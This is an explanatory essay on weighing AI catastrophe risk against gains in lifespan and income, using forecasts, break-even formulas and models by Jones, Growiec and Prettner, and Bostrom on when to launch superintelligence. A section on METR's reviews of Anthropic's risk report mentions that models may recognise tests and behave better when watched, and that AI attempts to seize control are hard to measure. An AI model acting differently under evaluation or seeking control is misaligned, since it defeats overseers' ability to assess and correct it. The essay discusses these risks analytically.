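For forecasts of mass death, the expected share of people killed depends on how many die in catastrophes short of extinction. The experts in the 2022 tournament gave a 12% chance of a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of people and a 3% chance of extinction, which leaves 9% for catastrophes short of extinction. If those all killed just over a tenth of people, the expected share killed would be about 3% + 0.9% = 3.9%. If they killed nearly everyone, it would be close to 12%. The 9% is only approximate because it is the difference between two group medians.

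### How much of the risk a decision removes

Only the risk that a decision adds should count against it. Suppose a country's AI companies have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and the country is considering a ban. If foreign companies would then build the same systems with an 8% risk, the ban would reduce the risk by only 2 percentage points. According to Gan, the AI Futures Project estimates that if the leading country stopped improving its best models, its closest rival would catch up in about a year. After that, a ban by one country would do little to reduce the risk unless the rival also stopped or researchers had used the year to develop better safety methods.

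The gap between the slow and rapid scenarios, 8 percentage points by 2100, is a rough guide to what a worldwide slowdown could achieve. But the forecasters were comparing two worlds, and the one with slow progress might also have more cautious governments or fewer wars. A law that slowed AI would not necessarily cause those other differences.

Forecasts of catastrophe from AI as a whole include dangers that would remain if superintelligence were banned, such as bioweapons made with narrower AI. Using such a forecast for the risk from superintelligence alone overstates the expected deaths from building it.

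### What tests of present systems can show

Tests provide much better evidence about today's models than about future ones. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, assesses the company's models as they stood on July 15. It covers the dangers from misaligned models, automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. The evaluation group METR then reviewed the first two parts.

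*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low. The reviewers' main reason was that the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They did not think that alignment training or safeguards could justify the same conclusion, and they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have blocked or redacted the review, but did neither.

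If the risk is low only because capabilities are limited, it will not stay low as capabilities grow. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again found that the catastrophic risk was low, this time with much more private data from Anthropic. But METR thought it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automating AI research. Two weeks later, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

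Anthropic acknowledges that capabilities and dangerous tendencies could change suddenly as models get larger, and that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. A model that knows it is being tested may behave better during the test. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to seize control, and that it is hard to set a confident upper limit on the risk even a few months ahead.

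These reviews help with the timing of the risk in a lifespan estimate, though they don't give a probability to use in one. If the risk from the models of mid-2026 was low, a constant yearly rate starting that summer puts too much of the danger in the first months and too little in the years when AI is more capable.

### Pandemics and other smaller catastrophes

AI could also kill many people without any takeover. The experts on the 2026 panel gave a 62% chance that AI will cause an event by 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, and the superforecasters gave 70%. An event that killed 50 people would hardly change average lifespan, because road crashes worldwide kill more people than that every half hour.

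A pandemic started with AI's help could be millions of times worse. In *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute asked specialists in biology and biosecurity how likely people were to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths, whether by accident or on purpose. Their median estimate was 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. Most expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but tests suggested that a model available in 2025 already had. The specialists also thought that safeguards on AI models and on companies that sell synthetic DNA could reverse most of that increase in risk.

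The extra risk is 1.2 percentage points a year, but the expected number of deaths depends almost entirely on the size of the epidemic:

| Deaths in the epidemic | Expected extra deaths a year |
|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1,200 |
| 22 million, as in the COVID-19 pandemic | 260,000 |
| 830 million, a tenth of the world | 10 million |

In the middle case, AI would add about a quarter as many deaths as road crashes cause. The last row is far too pessimistic as a forecast, because epidemics that large would be much rarer than those that kill 100,000 people. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters estimated a 0.8% chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100.

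Advice from AI doesn't necessarily enable beginners to do laboratory work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to attempt laboratory tasks similar to those involved in making a virus, with either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. Of those with AI, 5.2% completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without it (four or five people in each group).

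The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn most beginners into competent virologists, but it doesn't rule out a smaller benefit. The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks, and a combined analysis suggested that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6 times. Models have improved a great deal since then, and the trial did not test how much AI helps people who already have laboratory training.

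Adding a pandemic forecast to an AI forecast can count the same deaths twice, because a pandemic that terrorists started with AI's help might belong in both. Some members of the 2026 panel thought AI was becoming so involved in other dangers that they found it hard to imagine a catastrophe without it. Others treated those dangers as largely separate from AI.

### From 10% by 2100 to years of life

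Suppose someone estimates a 10% chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, with the risk spread evenly over the 74 years from 2027. If half of such catastrophes kill everyone and the other half kill nobody, the chance that AI kills everyone by 2100 is 5%.

People alive today have about 45 years left on average at present death rates, but they would lose fewer of those years in a later catastrophe. If everyone died in 2036, people alive today would lose about 35 years on average, counting those who had already died as losing nothing. The average loss would be 19 years for a catastrophe in 2056, 7 years for one in 2076 and about one year for one in 2096. Averaged over the whole period, it is about 17 years.

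| Assumption | Calculation | Average loss per person alive today |
|---|---|---|
| The whole 10% is an immediate risk that everyone dies | 10% × 45 years | 4.5 years |
| Only half of the catastrophes are lethal | 5% × 45 years | 2.3 years |
| The risk is also spread evenly up to 2100 | 5% × 17 years | 0.9 years |
| The decision would also remove only half of the risk | 2.5% × 17 years | 0.4 years |

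The last figure is less than a tenth of the first, although all four start from the same p(doom). The loss also depends on timing and age. If the entire 5% lethal risk fell within the next ten years, the average loss would be 2 years instead of 0.9. With the risk spread evenly up to 2100, a 20-year-old American would lose about 1.3 years and an 80-year-old about two weeks.

A 5% chance of killing 8.3 billion people amounts to 415 million expected deaths. Only about 60% of people alive today would still be living at the time of an average catastrophe in this period, so about 250 million of the expected deaths would be among them. The rest would be among people not yet born.

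These losses are measured against a future without advanced AI. If AI would otherwise have lengthened people's lives, a catastrophe would also take away those extra years.

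## Adding up gains and risks

The simplest way to combine gains and risks is to treat building advanced AI as a one-time choice, like the heart operation in the first example. With probability p everyone dies at once, and otherwise everyone gains G years on top of a baseline of B years. Expected remaining lifespan is then (1 − p)(B + G). Setting this equal to B gives the break-even risk:

p = G / (B + G)

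Here p can be either the chance that AI kills everyone or the expected share of people it kills. The table applies the formula to gains from earlier sections, with a baseline of 40 years.

| Change | Years gained per person | Break-even risk |
|---|---|---|
| Twice as many new drugs from 2027 | 0.02 (9 days) | 0.06% |
| AI heart alerts in hospitals, cautious estimate | 0.05 (20 days) | 0.14% |
| No more road deaths, for a 30-year-old | 0.17 (2 months) | 0.4% |
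| One extra point of economic growth for 30 years, rich country | 0.4 | 1% |
| The same growth in a poor country | 1 | 2.4% |
| No more ischaemic heart disease | 2 | 5% |
| Income doubles in a poor country, if the whole link with lifespan is causal | 5 | 11% |
| Death rates halve at every age | 8 | 17% |
| People live 60 more years instead of 40 | 20 | 33% |
| Ageing stops and people live 1,400 more years | 1,360 | 97% |

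The gains in the first four rows add up to about eight months, which would balance a risk of less than 2%. These gains don't require superintelligence, so if the baseline includes progress in narrower AI, they justify none of the risk of building superintelligence. The break-even risk exceeds a few per cent only if medicine greatly reduces death rates at most ages, and it exceeds 50% only if medicine slows ageing itself. Raising the baseline from 40 years to the better estimate of 45 lowers the break-even risks only slightly, for example from 33% to 31%.

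Bostrom calls this choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it the go/no-go model. He also weights years by their quality. If a year after success is worth k times a year now, the break-even risk is 1 − B/(k(B + G)). If people would live another 1,400 years after success, doubling the quality of life raises the break-even risk only from 97% to 99%. If they would live another 60 years, it raises the risk from 33% to 67%. Quality of life therefore matters more to the decision when the expected gain in lifespan is modest.

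Bostrom also notes that the tolerable chance of a misaligned superintelligence could be higher than the break-even risk, plausibly as high as 100%, because such a system might not kill everyone. The size of the difference depends on how long the survivors live. Suppose a failed launch kills half of all people, and success would give everyone 60 years. If the survivors got 60 years too, the tolerable chance of failure would be 67%. If they got only the 40 years they would have had without the launch, it would be 50%.

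### Income and lifespan in one model

People might also accept some risk of death in return for being richer. Jones asks how much extinction risk a planner who cares about everyone's welfare should accept for faster growth and longer lives. In the simplest version, society can run a powerful AI for as many years as it likes. Each year of use raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% chance of killing everyone.

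Society should stop running the AI when a year of life becomes worth more than 10 years of consumption, which is the growth rate divided by the annual risk. A year of life in the United States is now worth about six. How soon it reaches ten depends on risk aversion, which in this model measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If risk aversion is 1, society runs the AI for 40 years, consumption grows 55-fold and there is a one-in-three chance of extinction. If it is 2, society stops after four and a half years, having taken a 4% risk. If the annual risk is 2% instead of 1%, society should never switch the AI on in either case. Jones describes both risk figures as "completely made up".

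A second version makes the decision once, with all the risk at the start, and lets AI reduce death rates as well. The planner goes ahead if (1 − δ) × U₁ is greater than U₀, where δ is the chance that everyone dies, U₁ is total welfare after a success and U₀ is total welfare without AI. The highest acceptable risk is therefore

δ* = 1 − U₀/U₁

This is the break-even formula with welfare in place of years. To calculate welfare, Jones first gives each year of life a value that depends on consumption. With risk aversion of 2, that value is 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption relative to today's. A year is worth 6 now and can never be worth more than 7, however rich people become. Adding up all future years gives

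U = 7/(r + m) − 1/(r + m + g)

for each person alive at the start. Here m is the death rate, g is the growth rate of consumption, and r is the rate at which the planner discounts future welfare, minus the birth rate. (Births matter because the planner also counts people not yet born.)

Jones sets r at 1%. Without AI, the death rate is 1% and consumption grows by 2% a year, so welfare is U₀ = 7/0.02 − 1/0.04 = 325. If AI raises growth to 10%, welfare rises to 341.7, and the highest acceptable risk is 1 − 325/341.7 = 4.9%. If AI also halves the death rate, welfare is 458 and the highest acceptable risk is 29%. The next table gives Jones's results for three levels of risk aversion and includes the extreme case in which consumption immediately becomes infinite.

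| Risk aversion | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

Jones prefers the lower two rows because, with risk aversion of 1 or less, the planner would accept any chance of extinction short of certainty in return for infinite consumption. In the lower two rows, even infinite wealth adds little, since people in rich countries already get most of the value that a year of life can have.

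Longer life has no such ceiling. Jones says that mortality gains are "in the same units" as extinction risk, because both change the chance of being alive in a given year. If the yearly risk of extinction is δ and the yearly risk of dying from anything else is m, a person's chance of surviving T years is e^(−(δ + m)T), so only the sum of the two risks matters. When risk aversion is 2, halving the death rate without any extra growth gives an acceptable risk of 26%, so longer life accounts for almost all of the rise from 4.9% to 29%.

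### Testing the halved death rate

Jones's model has a constant death rate, so halving that rate doubles lifespan. Without discounting, this gives a break-even risk of 50%. Under Gompertz's law, the same halving adds only 7 to 8 years, so the break-even risk for someone with 40 years left is at most about 17% (8/48).

A rough calculation for one person can add discounting and income back in. It assumes the person would live exactly 40 more years without AI and 48 with it, and keeps Jones's 10% growth, 1% discounting and risk aversion of 2. The acceptable risk is then about 20%, compared with 29% in Jones's original. Growth alone accounts for about 6%. Jones's conclusion that longer life matters more than income still holds, but by a much smaller margin.

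The constant death rate also explains the model's most surprising result, that a planner who cares more about the distant future can accept a higher risk of extinction. When Jones lowers r from 1% to −0.45%, the planner accepts a risk of more than 90% in return for infinite consumption and half the death rate. The sum r + m falls from 0.55% without AI to 0.05% with it, which has the same effect on welfare as lengthening life from about 180 years to 2,000. Part of the effect arises because fewer deaths make the population grow faster forever. Jones checks the result with a fixed number of births and lives of fixed length, and finds that doubling the length of life then justifies a risk of up to 50%, while adding 8 years to an 80-year life would justify only 9%.

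How much consumption would grow without AI also matters. Houlden's *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (2024) extends the simplest version of the model, in which consumption stops growing once society switches the AI off. Allowing ordinary growth of 2% a year after the switch-off cuts the best running time from 37 years to 15 in one case, and in another makes it best not to use the AI at all. Jones's one-time version already includes 2% growth in the baseline.

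In Jones's model, a poor person also accepts a greater chance of extinction than a rich person with the same risk aversion, because the poor person gains more from extra consumption. Jones warns that the results are neither predictions nor recommendations, according to SIEPR's *At what point do we decide AI’s risks outweigh its promise?* (2024).

### Why another model accepts far less risk

*The Economics of p(doom)*, by the economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, reaches much lower figures from a similar comparison. It counts faster growth as the benefit of AI and leaves out longer life. With 30% growth, a 3% discount rate and risk aversion of 1.5, the planner accepts an immediate extinction risk of only 0.28%. (The paper's text misprints this as 0.0028%, but its table gives the proportion, 0.0028.) With risk aversion of 1 the figure is 45%, and with 2 it is about 1 in 87,000.

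Most of the difference from Jones comes from how well off people are at the start. Growiec and Prettner measure consumption as a multiple of the minimum needed to survive, and their results imply that people now consume about 47,000 times that minimum. At that level, extra consumption is almost worthless if risk aversion is above 1. With risk aversion of 1.5, a year of life would be worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with six years in Jones's model.

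The 0.28% is therefore a poor guide to how much risk people would accept for higher incomes, and no guide to how much they would accept for longer lives. In both models, though, growth alone justifies only a small risk when risk aversion is well above 1.

### Discounting later years

The break-even formula gives a year of life in the 25th century the same weight as next year, but many people value distant years less. Bostrom allows for this with a pure time preference, which gives later years less weight just because they are later. This discount has to leave out the chance of dying before reaching those years, because the model already counts that through the death rate.

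If m₀ is the death rate without superintelligence, m₁ is the rate after a success and ρ is the discount rate, the break-even risk becomes

1 − (m₁ + ρ)/(m₀ + ρ)

At a discount rate of 3%, a life expectancy of 40 years counts as 18.2 years and one of 1,400 years counts as 32.6, so the break-even risk falls from 97% without discounting to 44%. Even immortality would raise it only to 45%, because years beyond the first century have almost no weight. For a life expectancy of 1,400 years, the break-even risk is 61% at a discount rate of 1.5% and 32% at 5%.

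These figures are still too high because a constant death rate overstates early deaths, and discounting gives the early years the most weight. Using the three age groups from the baseline section gives a better approximation. At a 3% discount rate, their present lives count as about 23.5 years instead of 18.2, and the break-even risk for 1,400 years is about 28% instead of 44%.

There is no agreed discount rate. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, cite an analysis of many experiments in which adults discounted the future by about 33% a year on average. Economists usually assume about 5% in models of the whole economy. At 33%, Bostrom's formula gives a break-even risk of only 7% for 1,400 years of life. But a rate that high would make saving for a pension pointless for most people, so the rate probably describes impatience over weeks or months better than what people want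 for their whole lives.

Growiec and Prettner also examine how extinction risk affects impatience. Let m be a person's yearly risk of dying and M the yearly risk of human extinction. Someone who cares only about their own life multiplies the value of consumption t years from now by (1 − m)^t × (1 − M)^t, so the two risks have the same effect. For someone who cares about a whole family line, births can offset individual deaths. If births balance deaths, the only remaining reason for impatience in their model is M, because extinction would end the family line however many children it had.

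Growiec and Prettner call it a paradox that preventing extinction becomes a less attractive investment when people recognise a higher risk of it, because they then give the future less weight. For example, halving a 2% yearly extinction risk adds 50 years to humanity's expected survival (from 50 to 100), while halving a 0.2% risk adds 500.

The paradox mostly disappears for the lifespans of people alive today. Someone who would otherwise have 45 years left, at a constant death rate, would gain about 7 years from halving the 2% risk and about 2 years from halving the 0.2% risk. Individuals therefore have more reason to act when the danger is greater, at least within this range.

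### Are later years worth less?

Each extra year of life may add less value than the one before, which is a separate reason to value long lives less. Bostrom writes that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately, although the flip leaves their expected lifespan unchanged.

Studies in health economics suggest that the value people put on remaining life rises less than proportionally with its length. Bostrom takes a middle estimate from these studies, in which value grows as the number of remaining years to the power 0.74. Doubling a person's remaining life then makes it 67% more valuable, so the break-even risk is 40% instead of 50%.

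The table shows how discounting and diminishing value affect three cases. It uses constant death rates and a baseline of 40 years, and raises the discounted total to the power of 0.74 when both adjustments apply.

| Years left after success | No adjustment | 3% discounting | Diminishing value | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 17% | 8% | 13% | 6% |
| 60 | 33% | 15% | 26% | 11% |
| 1,400 | 97% | 44% | 93% | 35% |

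Discounting matters far more than diminishing value for very long lives. Even so, a power of 0.74 implies that people would accept up to a 40% risk of death to double their lifespan. That seems more than most people would accept, so the estimate may understate their caution. People in health studies also compare lifespans within the normal human range. Nobody has experience of valuing a second or third century of life, so the estimate could be badly wrong in either direction for lives that long.

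### Results by age

Old people have fewer years to lose than young people, so the same gain offsets a larger risk for them. This table uses American life expectancy and assumes the benefits arrive immediately.

| Age | Years left now | Break-even risk if death rates halve | If everyone gains 20 years | If everyone has 1,400 years left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 59.7 | 12% | 25% | 96% |
| 50 | 32 | 18% | 38% | 98% |
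| 85 | 6.7 | 33% | 75% | 99.5% |

If superintelligence had a 50% chance of killing everyone and would otherwise add 20 years to everyone's life, launching it would raise an 85-year-old's remaining life expectancy from 6.7 years to about 13. It would cut a 20-year-old's from 60 years to 40.

The advantage to old people depends on their living long enough to benefit. For an 80-year-old with 9.4 years left, the break-even risk for an immediate 20-year gain is 68%. If the gain takes 5 years to arrive, about 27% of people that age die first, and the break-even risk falls to 61%. If it takes 20 years, 96% die first, and the break-even risk falls to about 8%. For a 20-year-old, the same delay hardly changes the result. Old people should therefore accept more risk than the young only if they expect the medical benefits within a few years.

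The most detailed attempt to calculate such odds by year of birth is the pseudonymous forecaster's simulation from 2023, which also supplied the forecast for treating ageing in an earlier section. For an American born in 2001, it gives these probabilities:

| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| Dies before AGI arrives | 10% |
| Dies because of AGI | 35% |
| Survives AGI, but nobody ever solves ageing | 11% |
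| Survives AGI, but dies before someone solves ageing | 1% |
| Lives to see ageing solved | 43% |

The simulation draws an arrival date for AGI from a distribution based on Metaculus forecasts, with a median of 2034. Until AGI arrives, people die at the rates in an American life table for men. The chance of surviving AGI is the forecaster's own rough guess, which starts low and rises to 98% for later arrival dates.

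Under some assumptions about when AGI arrives and how risky it is, the two most likely outcomes for anyone born after about 1970 are dying because of AGI and living to see ageing solved. But if the median arrival date is 2056 and the risk falls from 15% in 2023 to 1% by 2060, most people have about a 1–4% chance of dying because of AGI. Both the date and the risk are guesses, and the estimated chance varies about tenfold depending on them.

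The simulation doesn't calculate expected lifespan, but it can be roughly estimated by assuming that people who die because of AGI live another 12 years on average, those who die before it arrives live another 45, and those who survive without a treatment live the normal 58. If solving ageing means 1,400 more years, expected remaining lifespan is about 620 years. If it means only 20 years more than normal, expected remaining lifespan is 49 years, nine fewer than without AGI. With these probabilities, a treatment has to add about 40 years for expected lifespan to match what it would be without AGI.

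An earlier calculation gave a 23-year-old British man a 3.7% chance of dying from AI within 30 years and a 5.3% chance of dying from all other causes, so AI made up 41% of his risk. One reader pointed out that if the AI figure could be ten times too high or too low, the share could range from about 6% to 87%. Others noted that the 3.7% came from an estimate of existential catastrophe, not of death. The forecaster behind the 2023 simulation warned against reading it as a reason to speed up AI, because safety work could raise the chance of surviving AGI without making the danger arrive sooner.

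### Common errors

A common mistake is to subtract the expected loss from the full gain, which counts the gain even for people killed by AI. With a baseline of 40 years, a gain of 20 years and a 40% risk, the mistaken calculation gives 20 − 0.4 × 40 = +4 years. The correct change is 0.6 × 60 − 40 = −4 years. The mistake raises the apparent break-even risk from 33% to 50%.

Double counting can inflate either the gains or the risks. Jones's halved death rate already includes many of the lives that new drugs, hospital alerts and higher incomes would save, so adding separate estimates for those counts the same lives twice. Some discount rates already allow for extinction, and a modeller who uses one and then subtracts a separate catastrophe risk counts that danger twice.

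Estimates also go wrong when the gains and losses cover different periods. Suppose AI would add 3 years to a baseline of 45 remaining years, and someone puts the chance that it kills everyone by 2100 at 10%. Treating that as an immediate risk gives a net loss of 1.8 years (0.9 × 48 − 45). But if the risk is spread evenly up to 2100, a catastrophe takes about 17 years from people alive today on average. At a 10% risk, the expected loss is 1.7 years, which leaves a net gain of about one year. Another mistake is to count drug benefits only up to 2060 while counting every year of life that a catastrophe would take away.

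Finally, the average can be very different from the typical outcome. With a 96% risk of extinction and a life expectancy of 1,400 years after success, expected lifespan is 56 years, more than the baseline of 40. Yet everyone dies at once in 96 of 100 possible futures. Surgeons can rely on averages because they treat many patients, and if an operation has a 10% risk of death, about 900 of every 1,000 patients survive. Humanity would take the risk of building a superintelligence that might kill everyone only once, so there would be no other cases to average over.

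A small chance of a very long life can greatly raise the average gain. If superintelligence had only a 1% chance of giving people 1,360 extra years and otherwise added nothing, the average gain would be 13.6 years and the break-even risk would be 25%. Most people who accepted that risk and survived would live no longer than they otherwise would have. An estimate should therefore report the chance of each outcome alongside the average, including the chance that people die sooner than they would without AI.

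## Whether to delay AI or speed it up

Governments and developers can delay launching superintelligence, an option the break-even formulas leave out because they compare only launching now with never launching. If safety research makes a launch less dangerous each year, waiting lowers the chance that everyone dies, but people keep dying of age and disease in the meantime. The best launch date depends on how fast the risk falls, how many people die each year and how much longer the survivors would live.

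### Bostrom's timing rule

Bostrom assumes a constant yearly death rate of m₀ before the launch and a lower rate of m₁ after a successful one. If p₀ is the chance that a launch today would kill everyone, a launch after t years does so with probability P(t) = p₀e^(−rt), where r is safety progress. (For a risk that falls by 10% a year, r is −ln 0.9, or 0.105.) Expected remaining lifespan is then

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − P(t))/m₁

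The first part is the years people live before the launch, and the second is the years they live after it.

To find the best date, suppose the risk now stands at P and consider waiting one more year. That has three effects, which can all be measured in post-launch lives of 1/m₁ years each:

- A safer launch saves a share rP of people.
- A share m₀ of people die during the year. A launch would have killed a share P of them anyway, so the loss is m₀(1 − P).
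- Everyone gets an extra year before the launch, which is worth m₁ of a post-launch life.

Waiting is worthwhile as long as rP + m₁ is greater than m₀(1 − P). Rearranging this gives the level of risk at which to launch:

P* = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r)

Suppose the risk is 20% today and falls by 10% a year. With Bostrom's death rate of 2.5% and 1,400 years of life after a success, P* is 18.6%, and the risk takes about 8 months to fall that far. If success gives people only 60 years, P* is 6.4% and the wait is about 11 years. The wait is longer because people who die before the launch miss out on fewer years.

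The longest waits come from safety progress that is neither very slow nor very fast. If the risk starts at 50%, Bostrom's figures favour an immediate launch when it falls by 1% a year, because waiting achieves so little. The best wait is 9.4 years when the risk falls by 10% a year and 1.7 years when it falls by 90%. (One of his published waits is wrong, as a reader noticed. For a 95% risk that falls by 1% a year, the formula gives 31.4 years instead of 14.3.)

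Another reader asked whether a society that repeated the calculation every year would postpone the launch forever. It wouldn't, because the rule is to launch once the risk falls to a set level, and the risk keeps falling. Bostrom still worries that people might procrastinate.

### Testing the death rate

The timing rule depends on how many people die during the wait. Bostrom's death rate of 2.5% implies about 200 million deaths a year, more than three times the real number.

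Using the real annual death rate of 0.75% in the formula lengthens the best wait in the main example from 8 months to about 11 years. This still isn't quite right, because a constant rate of 0.75% implies that people have 133 years left on average. A life table avoids both errors. If death rates at each age stay as they are, the share of today's population that dies each year rises from 0.75% now to about 1% in ten years, as those people age. A rough calculation on this basis gives a best wait of just under nine years.

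| Risk today | Yearly fall in risk | Best wait, constant 2.5% death rate | Best wait, real ages and death rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | None | None |
| 20% | 1% | None | None |
| 20% | 10% | 8 months | 9 years |
| 20% | 50% | 2.6 years | 4 years |
| 50% | 10% | 9.4 years | 16 years |

All the rows assume that people live 1,400 years after a successful launch. If everyone alive at the launch gains 20 years instead, the best delay for a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year is about 17 years, compared with 11 in Bostrom's model.

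The correction changes the date much more than it changes expected lifespan. In the main example, launching today gives an average of 1,120 years and waiting nine years gives about 1,200, which is 7% more. Waiting also cuts the chance that everyone dies from 20% to 8%. Someone who puts even a little extra weight on avoiding extinction could wait much longer than the rule suggests and lose little expected lifespan. The date matters more when success brings a smaller gain. If everyone gains 20 years, launching today gives an average of 52 years and waiting 17 years gives about 60.

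None of the readers who commented on Bostrom's paper when he posted it online questioned the 2.5%, and neither does the longest published critique, which comes from the mathematician Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*

Bostrom advises readers not to focus too much on exact numbers, and his fuller models include other downsides of waiting. With a 3% discount rate, the best wait in his main example is 2.6 years. If life after a successful launch is also twice as good as life now, he favours an immediate launch. With real death rates, the best wait in that case is about two years instead. The correction is smaller there because most of the harm from waiting comes from postponing a better life rather than from deaths.

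### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

Safety progress is unlikely to be steady. Bostrom expects researchers to make moderate progress before AGI exists, because they can study only its predecessors. Once they have AGI, they can run it in confinement, look for ways it fails and use it to speed up their own work. He calls the resulting burst of progress a "safety windfall" and expects progress to slow as researchers solve the easier problems.

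His multiphase model therefore separates the time until AGI exists from any deliberate pause after that and before full deployment. The table shows one of his eight scenarios, in which AGI is available immediately and the risk starts at 20%.

| Period after AGI becomes available | Yearly fall in risk | Risk at the end of the period |
|---|---|---|
| First 3.6 months | 70% | 13.9% |
| Next year | 25% | 10.5% |
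| Next 5 years | 5% | 8.1% |
| After that | 2% | Keeps falling slowly |

The best pause in this scenario is 1.3 years, just long enough to halve the risk. It is 3.6 months if the starting risk is 5%, and 6.3 years if the starting risk is 80% or more. These calculations assume a 3% discount rate, a doubled quality of life and diminishing value for extra years of life.

The best pauses often end when a period in the table does, because progress suddenly slows then. Bostrom's conclusion that a pause should last months or a few years therefore depends heavily on his guesses about how long the fast progress would continue. If researchers could keep cutting the risk by 25% a year for five years, a longer pause could be worthwhile.

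Using a 2.5% death rate distorts the results less here. Bostrom also ran the scenario with a death rate of 0.07% during the pause. For a starting risk of 20%, the best pause was still 1.3 years, so the real death rate, which lies between the two, should give the same answer. For a starting risk of 50%, the lower death rate lengthened the best pause from 1.3 years to 6.3.

In another version, Bostrom lets society choose how quickly to reach AGI as well as how long to pause. Suppose AGI would normally arrive in five years, and the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year until AGI arrives. The best plan, which Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to skip the five years if possible and then pause for 1.3 years. The risk at launch would be 10.5%, compared with 8.2% if AGI arrived on schedule and a 3.6-month pause followed, but the launch would come four years sooner.

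This plan assumes that the windfall would be just as large if developers had rushed, but researchers might need those five years to develop the tests and tools they would use on the finished system. Access to a system doesn't guarantee that researchers can quickly tell whether it is safe. In 2026, for example, METR was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk from its models. The plan also works only if developers pause at the end, when commercial and military pressure to deploy would be strongest.

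### Treating ageing without superintelligence

Bostrom acknowledges that the case for an early launch weakens if people could live much longer without one. He writes that if people became confident that ageing would slow by 90% within five years, even without AGI, it might make sense to wait 50 years for a much safer launch. Most people alive now would still be there to benefit, and the extra risk of death would be less than that of waiting ten years at present death rates.

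In his tables, if the death rate during the pause fell to 0.07%, the best pause in the scenario above, with a discount rate of 1.5%, would be 5.1 years for a starting risk of 20% and 14.9 years for 50%. If the death rate doubled to 5%, perhaps because AI had made wars or engineered pandemics more likely, the best pause for a 20% risk would be less than seven months.

Bostrom says a breakthrough against ageing could delay the best launch date "considerably", but one of his readers objected that he never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is. He tries many rates of safety progress, but his main tables leave out the possibility of a breakthrough. This is partly why launching as soon as possible looks best in much of his analysis.

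Suppose there is a 30% chance that medicine can stop ageing in 20 years without superintelligence. About 80% of people alive today would live to see it. Expected remaining lifespan without superintelligence would then be about 370 years instead of 45, and the break-even risk of an immediate launch would fall from 97% to about 73%. With a 10% chance, it would fall to about 89%.

In reply to readers, Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine would justify waiting longer, but said that it had been slow so far. He added that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, which he considers another reason why any pause should come as late as possible. Society would then have the most capable medical AI it could get without taking the risk of building superintelligence.

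### Deaths during a pause

The most common argument for speeding up AI is that many people would die during a delay. Deaths are likely to rise from about 62 million a year now to around 74 million by 2035 as the population ages. About 680 million people would therefore die during a ten-year pause, equal to 8% of today's population.

This is an upper limit on the number of lives lost to delay, because it assumes that AI would have prevented every one of those deaths. If AI could prevent only deaths from noncommunicable diseases, the total would be about 500 million, and if it had only an even chance of doing so, the expected number would be 250 million. The figure also counts lives rather than years of life. Most people who die in any decade are old, so delay would deprive them of few years if AI only cured a few diseases, but of more than a thousand years each if it stopped ageing.

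We also have to weigh the deaths against the catastrophe that a pause might prevent. Suppose an immediate launch has a 10% chance of killing everyone. If success would give people 1,400 years, a ten-year pause raises expected lifespan only if it cuts the risk to about 2% or less. If success would add 20 years, cutting the risk to about 9% is enough. But if the starting risk is only 2%, a ten-year pause lowers expected lifespan in both cases, even if it eliminates the risk.

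People can accept that delaying AI may delay medical advances and still favour delay. An essay on Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI, argues that AI could put hundreds of millions of superhuman researchers to work on medicine, where tens of thousands of top scientists work now, so a cure for cancer that might otherwise arrive in 2200 could come within years. The writer has grandparents in their nineties and thinks faster AI may be their best chance of living much longer, but still wants developers to slow down because nobody could recover from a catastrophe.

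Some readers of the essay doubted that more researchers would help so much, because trials, manufacturing and distribution would still take time. If treatments took decades to arrive after superintelligence, the deaths in those decades would happen with or without a pause. A ten-year pause would still postpone the treatments by ten years, but discounting would make that delay count for less, and other medicine would have longer to improve.

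The number of deaths a pause would lead to also depends on what it covers. One reader argued that slowing general-purpose language models need not slow medical AI, self-driving cars or robots. Others replied that more capable language models might automate medical research, and that AI specialised in biology could be dangerous too. A ban limited to superintelligence would still allow narrower medical AI, so it would lead to fewer deaths than the estimated 680 million.

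### The case for a long delay

Yudkowsky and Soares want countries to ban advanced AI, the computing infrastructure that supports it and research into better algorithms. Their proposed treaty has no end date, but Bostrom says they seem to want superintelligence eventually, presumably after a very long delay. They suggest that genetically engineered geniuses could help make superintelligence safe.

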